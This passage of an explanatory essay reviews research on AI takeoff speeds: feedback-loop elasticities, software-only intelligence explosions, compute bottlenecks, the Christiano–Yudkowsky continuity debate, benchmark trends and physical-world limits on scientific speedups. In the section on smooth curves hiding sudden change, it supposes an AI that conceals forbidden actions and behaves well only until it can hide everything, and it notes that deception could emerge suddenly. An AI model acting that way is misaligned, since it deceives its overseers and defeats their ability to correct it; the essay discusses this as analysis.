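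The next step adds AI capability, C. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. To get the strength of this loop, one multiplies the elasticities along it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and that each 1 per cent of capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.5 per cent. The strength of the loop is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding the direct effect of past progress gives the total elasticity:

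total = (effect of A on Ȧ) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on Ȧ)

Acceleration sustains itself if the total is greater than one. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is Ȧ divided by A. If A and Ȧ both rise by 1 per cent, the growth rate stays the same and progress is exponential. If Ȧ rises by more than that, the growth rate goes up, and if it rises by less, progress gradually slows. If we use the invented value of 0.4 for the loop, a direct effect of 0.5 gives a total of 0.9 and progress slows, while a direct effect of 0.7 gives 1.1 and progress accelerates.

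In this model, a machine able to design better machines might not cause the explosion that I. J. Good thought would unquestionably follow. Even fully automated research can slow down if good ideas become scarce fast enough. The elasticities can also change as progress continues, so an acceleration may start and then stop.

### How close the loop is to the threshold

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product has to exceed one:

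(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into a single score. The index's relationship with training computation implies a value of about 6.5 for the last factor, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

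The middle factor therefore has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so the loop would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

The observed figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent on average, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. At 15 per cent per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that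 the effect of each point has been growing.

Even the 9 per cent figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold estimate is very likely an overestimate, and it was for Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Human labour is also only one input to research, so a company whose staff work four times as fast doesn't necessarily make four times as much progress.

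Other uncertainties could put the gain above the threshold. The 9 per cent is an average over about a year and a half, so the recent figure could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent, which is above the 15 per cent threshold. The threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9 per cent. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the calibration assumes, the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

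The central figures seem to show that the gains are still below the threshold but getting closer to it, though different inputs from the same paper could lead to a different answer. Chan and colleagues also say that the gains are below the threshold and probably approaching it, but they cite an earlier version of this analysis, so their agreement adds little independent support. AI companies could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents.

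An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from one process and half from another, and AI can improve only the second. Even if AI eliminates that half, the total cost only halves, which is Amdahl's law again. METR found something similar when it had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to human effort diminished much more slowly.

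### Whether software alone could cause an explosion

Eth and Davidson consider a more extreme case, where AI can do all of AI research and the number of chips then stays fixed. Workers would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes AI systems that match human experts but cost no more to run than current ones.

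Whether such a workforce would keep accelerating depends on how fast the work gets harder. In Eth and Davidson's simplified example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes one and a half times as many as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. An infinite number of doublings would then fit into eight months, though physical limits would stop this at some point.

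Eth and Davidson summarise this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the example, r is about 0.6 for the fizzle and 1.7 for the explosion. The dividing line is an r of one, which under full automation is the same condition as a total elasticity of one in the model of Cunningham and colleagues.

Past data allow rough estimates of r. For the training of image-recognition systems, the central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4 after allowing for improvements that this figure misses, such as new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and the extra chips may have caused some of the improvement. They give a 30 to 60 per cent chance that software alone would produce an explosion if people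 did nothing to stop it.

Chan and colleagues cite newer estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at those levels, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But in two of the three areas the uncertainty range extends well below one, and the calculation leaves out possible shortages of data or computing power.

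*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how serious a shortage of computing power would be by studying OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily substitute one for the other will shift strongly towards whichever has become cheaper, while a company that needs them in fixed proportions will keep buying both. The elasticity of substitution measures the strength of this response. If it is above one, millions of AIs doing research could make up for a lack of chips. If it is below one, they would eventually run out of useful work to do without more chips, and an intelligence explosion would be possible only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion.

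Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two ways of measuring computing. When they counted total computing power used for research, the elasticity was 2.58, which suggests that thinking can easily replace computing. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to wages, although each unit of computing became cheaper.

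Both results rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing the companies used for research, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the ratio changed much over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. There is also another reason to distrust the first. If it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should have made no difference, but doing so reversed the result.

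The disagreement with Eth and Davidson is about how large an experiment has to be for researchers to learn from it. If small experiments are enough, better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs, so researchers can run more of them on a fixed stock of chips. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best models, better algorithms don't help in this way, because developers also use them to train even larger models and the experiments have to grow too. Eth and Davidson concede that if the best model were the size of a hypothetical GPT-12, researchers might not learn much about it from experiments on a model the size of GPT-3.

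OpenAI successfully predicted properties of GPT-4 from much smaller models, which is evidence that small experiments can be informative. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than discovering which new method will work best there. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computation but relatively small gains with less, so a researcher who could run only small experiments might have underrated it.

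Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms have recently improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If good algorithms need ever larger computers, progress would slow once the supply of chips stopped growing. They also suggest a different explanation, that researchers may have looked for algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have them. If the supply of chips were fixed, people or AI systems might look for and find different algorithms.

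Present evidence can't settle this, so a software-only explosion is possible but far from certain. Even if the supply of chips limits progress, progress could still be fast by the standards of most institutions. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI brings in money that pays for more chips.

### How fast progress would be in each case

Software could improve quickly even if its progress were slowing down. Eth and Davidson imagine that software is doubling every month when AI takes over all of the research. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still become about 30 times better in the first ten months, which they consider roughly comparable to a year of AI progress today from all sources. A legislature that needed a year to respond would see five doublings before its law came into force. If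 r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the legislature could not follow events step by step.

Faster thinking would make up little of this improvement. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold improvement in software might bring a thousand times as many AI systems doing research, each thinking only four times as fast, with the rest of the improvement going into greater ability. For example, 30,000 expert-level systems working at 30 times human speed might be replaced by 30 million much more capable ones working at 120 times human speed. An explosion of this kind would therefore depend little on clock speed.

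Faster progress in AI research would not necessarily make AI better at everything else, either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to be part of the feedback loop. An AI system can find out within minutes or hours whether a faster piece of training code works, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was sound. Skills with quick and reliable feedback, such as programming and mathematics, could therefore improve at an accelerating rate while others lagged behind. Progress in these skills could still improve the others, for instance if an AI system discovered how models could learn new skills from far fewer examples.

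## Whether AI capabilities grow steadily or in jumps

People could adapt even to faster AI research if each new system were only a little better than the last and they had time to study it. The best-known case for expecting such small steps is *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay in detail. Both accept that progress will look continuous on some measure, but they disagree about whether that measure will matter.

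### Why weaker versions should come first

Christiano argues that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, because it is easier and many people are trying. He also argues that the slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful, so it would already transform economies and armies. If so, superintelligent AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had changed a great deal. Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement and expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it.

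He turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double.

For output to double in four years, it must grow by an average of 19 per cent a year. Growth that fast would be impossible to miss, but it might not be obvious early on. If output grew by 5, 10, 20 and 45 per cent in successive years, it would double, but most of the growth would come in the last year. A government that watched only the economic statistics might have two years of clear warning before the much faster phase began. Christiano isn't certain there would be even this much warning. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

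### How a smooth curve can hide a sudden change

Yudkowsky grants that precursors nearly always exist. An hour before physicists in Chicago had the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, they had one that was almost self-sustaining. But he thinks a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology has far less than 95 per cent of the effect. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to earlier AI methods, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

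*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the point with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. After four years its IQ is 8, and a year later it is 24, which might merit a paper in a minor journal. In the seventh year its IQ rises from 73 to 219, and society changes completely. The growth rate is constant, but people care far more about some parts of the curve than others.

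An AI's own choices could also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose an AI wants to do something its operators would forbid, but can hide only 95 per cent of what it does. It will probably behave well, because it expects them to catch it. Once it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason to wait, so its behaviour changes suddenly even if its skill at concealment grew slowly.

The two men argued longest about Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees with humans, which he takes to show that a small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it missed easy improvements in those skills. He says AI companies will make such improvements as they go, because they are trying to make their products useful. Yudkowsky answers that the small change was available whatever evolution was selecting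 for, and that AI researchers could come across it too.

Christiano's reply seems a good reason to expect steady progress in the skills that companies measure and sell, but it is less reassuring about other skills. He says that rapid change is common in features of a technology that nobody is trying to improve. An ability to deceive people, for instance, could appear suddenly as a by-product of general improvement.

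### A new kind of AI

A jump could also come from outside today's line of research. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a fairly simple, undiscovered learning method could. His evidence is that people invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design. He guesses that once the new method does anything impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. This might take two years at most, and a single training run might be enough. In *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

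Byrnes expects so little research to be needed because of how the new AI would learn. Language models get a head start by imitating human writing, but a brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes little more. Byrnes also can't think of a bottleneck that would let an AI do impressive things yet keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he challenges people who expect a slow transition to name one.

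The brain shows that a powerful learning method exists, but that doesn't mean the last stretch of research would be short. The figure of 0 to 30 person-years for that research is a guess. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake.

He cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote, as an example of how long a solution can elude people. In November 2026, AI helped to prove it, which counts against his prediction that language models would remain tools, like search engines, and never become researchers. If he is wrong about them, they might become superintelligent before anyone finds the new method, or they might find it themselves. He says that their finding it wouldn't change his view of what happens afterwards. Smooth progress in language models can't rule out his scenario, because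 the scenario concerns a different kind of AI.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts has studied how often other technologies jumped. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate it was worth, and counts it as large if it was worth at least a hundred. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events caused large and clear jumps in the 38 trends the project examined. For example, over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives went from about half the strength of TNT to about twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT by the same measure.

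About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers picked trends they suspected of containing jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 per cent. Its author acknowledged that a stricter test might confirm only a third of these, or 8 per cent of the technologies. The two AI trends in the AI Impacts study, in chess and image recognition, contained no substantial jump.

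Some of the jumps had gradual causes. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of the fastest ocean liners of the decade, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Over the next sixteen years aeroplanes steadily gained speed and range. This progress did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when an aeroplane could fly the whole way, about four times as fast as the best liner. The jump would have astonished anyone who looked only at crossing times, but it could have been predicted from the range of aeroplanes. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missiles. The measure an institution watches can therefore greatly affect how much warning it gets.

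The study also gives Christiano some support. Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in explosive power per kilogram, but at first they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction. Yet they allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city, and smooth progress in cost would have been a poor way to judge the consequences of that change.

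Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If further checks confirm it, a government that sees a jump should prepare for faster progress afterwards.

### What tests of AI show

The most closely watched trend in AI is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that the doubling time might have dropped to between three and five months in 2024, but it based this on only six data points.

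METR has since added longer tasks and updated its estimates. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, puts the new pace at tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. It argues that companies can't keep expanding it so fast once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

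For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. They then checked how well each curve predicted results it had not yet seen. Three of the measures had clearly accelerated: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. (The time horizon is on a logarithmic scale here, so a straight line means steady doubling.)

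The fourth measure comes from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems where a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so the researchers might have missed a change in pace. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so progress in other skills may not have accelerated.

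Estimates of the acceleration also vary. Epoch AI has separately estimated that growth sped up by 90 per cent on the capabilities index, from April 2024, and by 40 per cent on time horizons, from October 2024. A 40 per cent speed-up shortens a seven-month doubling time to five months, not four.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic problem that test scores can rank people or AI systems without showing how far apart they are. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but nobody would say they are 50 per cent better. The Epoch index has risen in roughly a straight line while time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis says both show essentially the same progress on different scales, and there is no special reason to treat either scale as the right one.

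Treating time horizons as a direct measure of capability leads to odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 719. By that measure, this one update advanced AI by 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress combined.

Lewis also suspects that the tests themselves produced some of the 2024 acceleration. METR's original set combines very short tasks with much longer ones, which require many successful steps in a row. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 90 to 95 per cent raises its success rate on a ten-step task from about 35 to 60 per cent. The same improvement per step therefore makes a bigger difference on long tasks, so the trend would steepen as models moved on to them even if the models were improving no faster than before. Newer tests in the Epoch index also separate models more sharply than older ones do.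 WeirdML, a single test, showed no acceleration, which fits this explanation, but Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

If Lewis is right, whether progress looks steady or sudden depends partly on the scale one chooses, and both sides of the debate should be less confident. Law can avoid part of the problem by asking questions with definite answers about particular abilities, such as whether an AI can do a month-long programming job without help and when it first could.

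### Claude Mythos Preview

The most discussed recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch index, partly from internal tests. A straight line fitted to the scores of its eight earlier leading models rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, equivalent to about five months of progress at the old rate.

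AI Impacts ignores jumps worth less than ten years of progress, so Mythos Preview falls far short of its threshold. That standard may be too strict for AI, since ten years ago there were no chatbots like today's. But the data can't show whether Mythos Preview started a faster trend. Anthropic calculated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure mostly reflects the jump itself, because Opus 4.6 came only two months before Mythos Preview.

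METR's measurement doesn't settle the matter either. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put the time horizon of an early version of Mythos at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If time horizons double every four months, two months of normal progress would have raised that to about 17 hours, so a true value of 16 hours would mean there was no jump. A value of 55 hours would mean almost nine months of progress in two, and 8.5 hours would mean that the newer model was worse.

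The uncertainty is so large because METR had too few hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed much longer ones. Such tests work least well for the most capable models, where a sudden change would matter most.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above the old trend line. This is weak evidence that progress had returned to the trend, because Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was less capable, so it didn't show where Anthropic's best models were heading. Mythos Preview also had little time to speed up work on its successor in the nine days after it was announced, although Anthropic's staff had already been using it internally for some time. Anthropic credited the jump to human research, which gives little support to the idea that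 AI was already speeding up its own development.

Even so, five months' worth of extra progress was enough for Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at attacking software. As Yudkowsky argued, a modest gain on a general index can take a model past a point where people have to treat it very differently.

### The mathematical problems solved in 2026

Mathematics provides a clearer case of sudden change. In December 2026 *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis that djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the annual rate was sixteen times the previous single-year record of four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the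 AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI had not simply specialised in finding them.

The underlying skill probably grew more smoothly than the number of solved problems. Epoch's mathematics index had accelerated in 2024, but it had shown years of improvement, first on school competition problems and then on research-level questions. That improvement didn't add a famous open problem to the list of solved ones, because an almost complete proof doesn't count. Much as with the Atlantic crossing, steady gains didn't change the record until they passed a threshold, and then they changed it enormously.

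Christiano was therefore right that weaker versions would come first, at least in mathematics. But anyone judging their progress by the number of famous problems solved would have had a poor idea of what was about to happen. That number also depends on how much effort companies put into such problems. The list has only a hundred problems, so this pace can't last long. Fields where results are harder to check may not follow the same pattern.

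### When smooth growth outruns a response

Like Yudkowsky's doubling series, the trend in time horizons could outrun the law without any jumps. If something doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

2<sup>T/d</sup>

Suppose a law takes three years from first proposal to taking effect. If time horizons double every seven months, they go through just over five doublings in that period and grow about 35-fold. If they double every four months, they go through nine doublings and grow 512-fold.

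| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth | A one-day task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 5.1 | 35 times | seven working weeks |
| Four months | 9 | 512 times | about two working years |

Legislators who started with AI that could do a day's programming would finish with AI that could do a seven-week project at the slower rate of growth, or a two-year project at the faster one. Rules written for the first system might require a person to check its work every evening, which would make little sense for the later one. To keep the growth in project length under tenfold, legislators would have to finish within 23 months at the slower rate or 13 months at the faster one. As Lewis would point out, AI that can do projects 512 times as long is not necessarily 512 times as capable. The trend may also well slow before then.

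Institutions also need time to notice that a trend has changed. Epoch dated the faster growth in time horizons to October 2024 and published its test of several measures eighteen months later, in April 2026. METR had raised the possibility of faster growth earlier, but on very thin evidence. Time horizons that double every four months grow almost 23-fold in eighteen months. A regulator that waited for solid statistics would have used up half of a three-year response time before acting.

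### Progress that outsiders cannot see

All these trends rely on models that companies have released or let others test. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

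A constant delay between building and releasing a model wouldn't create a jump. If every model came out six months after it was built, the public trend would have the same shape as the internal one but run six months behind, giving outsiders six months less warning.

A changing delay between development and release can make steady progress look like a jump. For example, a company's internal models might double their time horizon every four months. The company normally releases them at once, but then holds everything back for a year because of safety concerns. Outsiders see no progress that year and may conclude that AI has stalled. When the company releases its latest model, they see an eightfold jump in one day, although the time horizon had doubled three times at its usual pace inside the company.

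Withholding a dangerous model may be the right decision, and it gives the company more time to study the model. But it weakens one of the main reasons to think gradual progress is safer. Christiano expected policymakers to have time to react because weaker AI would already be changing the world. If a company never releases its intermediate models, perhaps only its staff will get that warning.

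## How fast AI can change the world outside the computer

Step 4 of the speed argument is that faster AI research will make the outside world change faster too. The size of the speedup depends on how much of the work is thinking and how long the rest takes. However quickly AI improves, a new drug still has to work in patients, and a new power station still needs concrete and planning permission.

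### Experiments in calendar time

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked "thinkism", his term for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he quotes a scenario in which a superhuman AI learns to design artificial proteins within hours and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers the ingredients of a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones. Kelly argues that "not much" would really happen on the day after such an AI appeared.

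Kelly thinks that science often lacks data that more thinking can't replace. An AI could read everything ever written about ageing and still not know how cells age, because nobody has done the experiments that would show it. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because the processes in cells take that long. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Computer simulations can run faster, but scientists have to check them against the real world, where events don't speed up. In a 2017 essay, he added that a simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates only by leaving something out.

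Models that leave things out can still work very well. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't track every atom as a protein folds, yet it did far better than decades of careful physical modelling. It learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so Kelly is right that experiments came first. But researchers can now get a useful prediction for a new protein without repeating that work.

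*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, suggests that AI could run experiments faster, get more out of each one, run many at once and choose better ones. A more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what another would learn from a thousand. People have also missed discoveries when they already had everything they needed. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first well-documented flights took place in 1783.

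The essay's main precedent is the Second World War. It estimates that innovation ran three to four times as fast as before, even though the physical processes in experiments were no faster. That figure is only an impression, and the essay overcredits the war by listing radar among its inventions, since Britain had working radar stations before the fighting began. But the war shows how far money, talent and urgency can shorten a large physical project. Even then, six and a half years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test.

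Kelly's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt a transformation that takes days, but little reason to doubt one that takes a decade. He tells readers they can relax, but that doesn't follow from his argument. A discovery that needed ten rounds of month-long experiments would take less than a year, and many legislatures would need longer to respond.

### What holds intelligence back

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to work out how much faster science could go in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He rejects both instant transformation and the view that greater intelligence would add very little. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and extra intelligence is similarly of little use when something else is in short supply. Amodei lists five things that might be:

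- Time in the outside world. Cells, machines and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Predictability. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could forecast them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Human consent and cooperation. Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone may do, sometimes for bad reasons.
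- Physical possibility. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects most of these limits, though not physical laws, to loosen over time because intelligence can find ways around them. For example, AI might develop experiments on cells in a dish to replace those on live animals, or design instruments to collect the missing data.

He then guesses that AI would produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He assumes this AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He reasons that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, typically a new tool or technique. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part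 of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

CRISPR was delayed by a missing idea, but other discoveries had to wait for equipment. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012, after building a collider powerful enough to produce it. Amodei's tenfold speedup depends on how common each kind of delay is, and he gives examples rather than a count. He is very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year, because experiments and equipment have to go through several rounds however clever their designers are.

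### A simulation of scientific search

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu used a simulation to separate the benefit of choosing good experiments from the time they take.

A simulated researcher in Luuk's model faces 100 hypotheses that may be worth confirming, some already confirmed at the start. Most versions add several hundred that can never help. The researcher tests one hypothesis at a time, and every test takes the same time whether or not it succeeds. A success raises the researcher's score and may open up further hypotheses that build on it.

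Luuk represents intelligence by a number, β, the probability that the researcher picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. An ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one has 0.9. If a share r of the available hypotheses would help, the chance that the next test succeeds is

β + (1 − β) × r

When half the hypotheses would help, this chance is 0.95 for the superintelligent researcher and 0.55 for the ordinary one, so the first is only 1.7 times as fast. When one in a hundred would help, the chances are 0.901 and 0.109, and the first is 8.3 times as fast. The ratio can't exceed nine, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1.

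Luuk ran the simulation 3,000 times, with five levels of intelligence and six kinds of problem. In the easiest kind, where the researcher already knew 70 of the 100 hypotheses and there were no duds, superintelligence made the search only 1.8 times as fast. Adding three duds for every real hypothesis raised the advantage to 7.5 times, almost entirely because the ordinary researcher wasted more tests, while the superintelligent one went from about 12 tests to about 13. When each test took 100 units of time, to represent physical experiments, even a researcher that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units, compared with 9.4 in a digital version where each test took one unit.

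Luuk calls this a dilemma for anyone who expects new physical technology to produce a fast takeoff. If the remaining problems are easy, superintelligence has little advantage over ordinary intelligence. If they are hard, it has a large advantage but still has to wait for the test results.

Most of these numbers follow from choices Luuk made in advance. Both 902 units and 9.4 units amount to about nine tests, so the gap between them comes mostly from the assumption that physical tests take 100 times as long. The simulation can't show how long nine tests would take in reality. The researcher would finish in under two weeks if each test took a day, but would need nine years if each were a year-long trial. The ceiling of nine also depends on the value of β for an ordinary researcher. When Luuk tried a β of 0.009, the ceiling was 100 and the measured advantage was 55.

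The model also leaves out two of the methods in *Think Twice*. An AI that controlled many laboratories could test hundreds of hypotheses at once, and it could invent quicker tests. Luuk replies that a new method of testing would itself need slow tests before anyone could trust it. That is true, but researchers would only have to do those slow tests once, and could then use the new method thousands of times.

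Luuk found that institutional delays can reduce a superintelligent researcher's advantage. In the digital version, ten of the most important hypotheses needed authorisation, which took 20 times as long as a normal test. The advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because a researcher who wastes little time on bad ideas spends a larger share of their time waiting for permission.

### From invention to everyday use

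A discovery changes little until people use it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform economies and societies over decades. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which is the development of products, and from adoption and diffusion, the spread of a technology into use. In an example from the legal journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when large numbers of law firms take up the tool.

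Each stage has its own delays. Narayanan, in a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, points out that an AI can pass the bar exam without being ready to practise law, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Once a reliable product exists, organisations may have to change before they get much out of it. Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories, where owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and much more from rearranging the factory around many small ones. Slow adoption can also hold back invention, since some systems have to learn from use. This is partly why self-driving cars took decades.

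Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can be poor predictors of what happens to a profession. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan says projections still show the profession growing for decades, although nobody seems to have identified a task at which radiologists beat AI.

He also reports that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25 per cent more productive. The figures predate AI agents that can do a day's work, so both the hours and the gain per hour may well be higher now.

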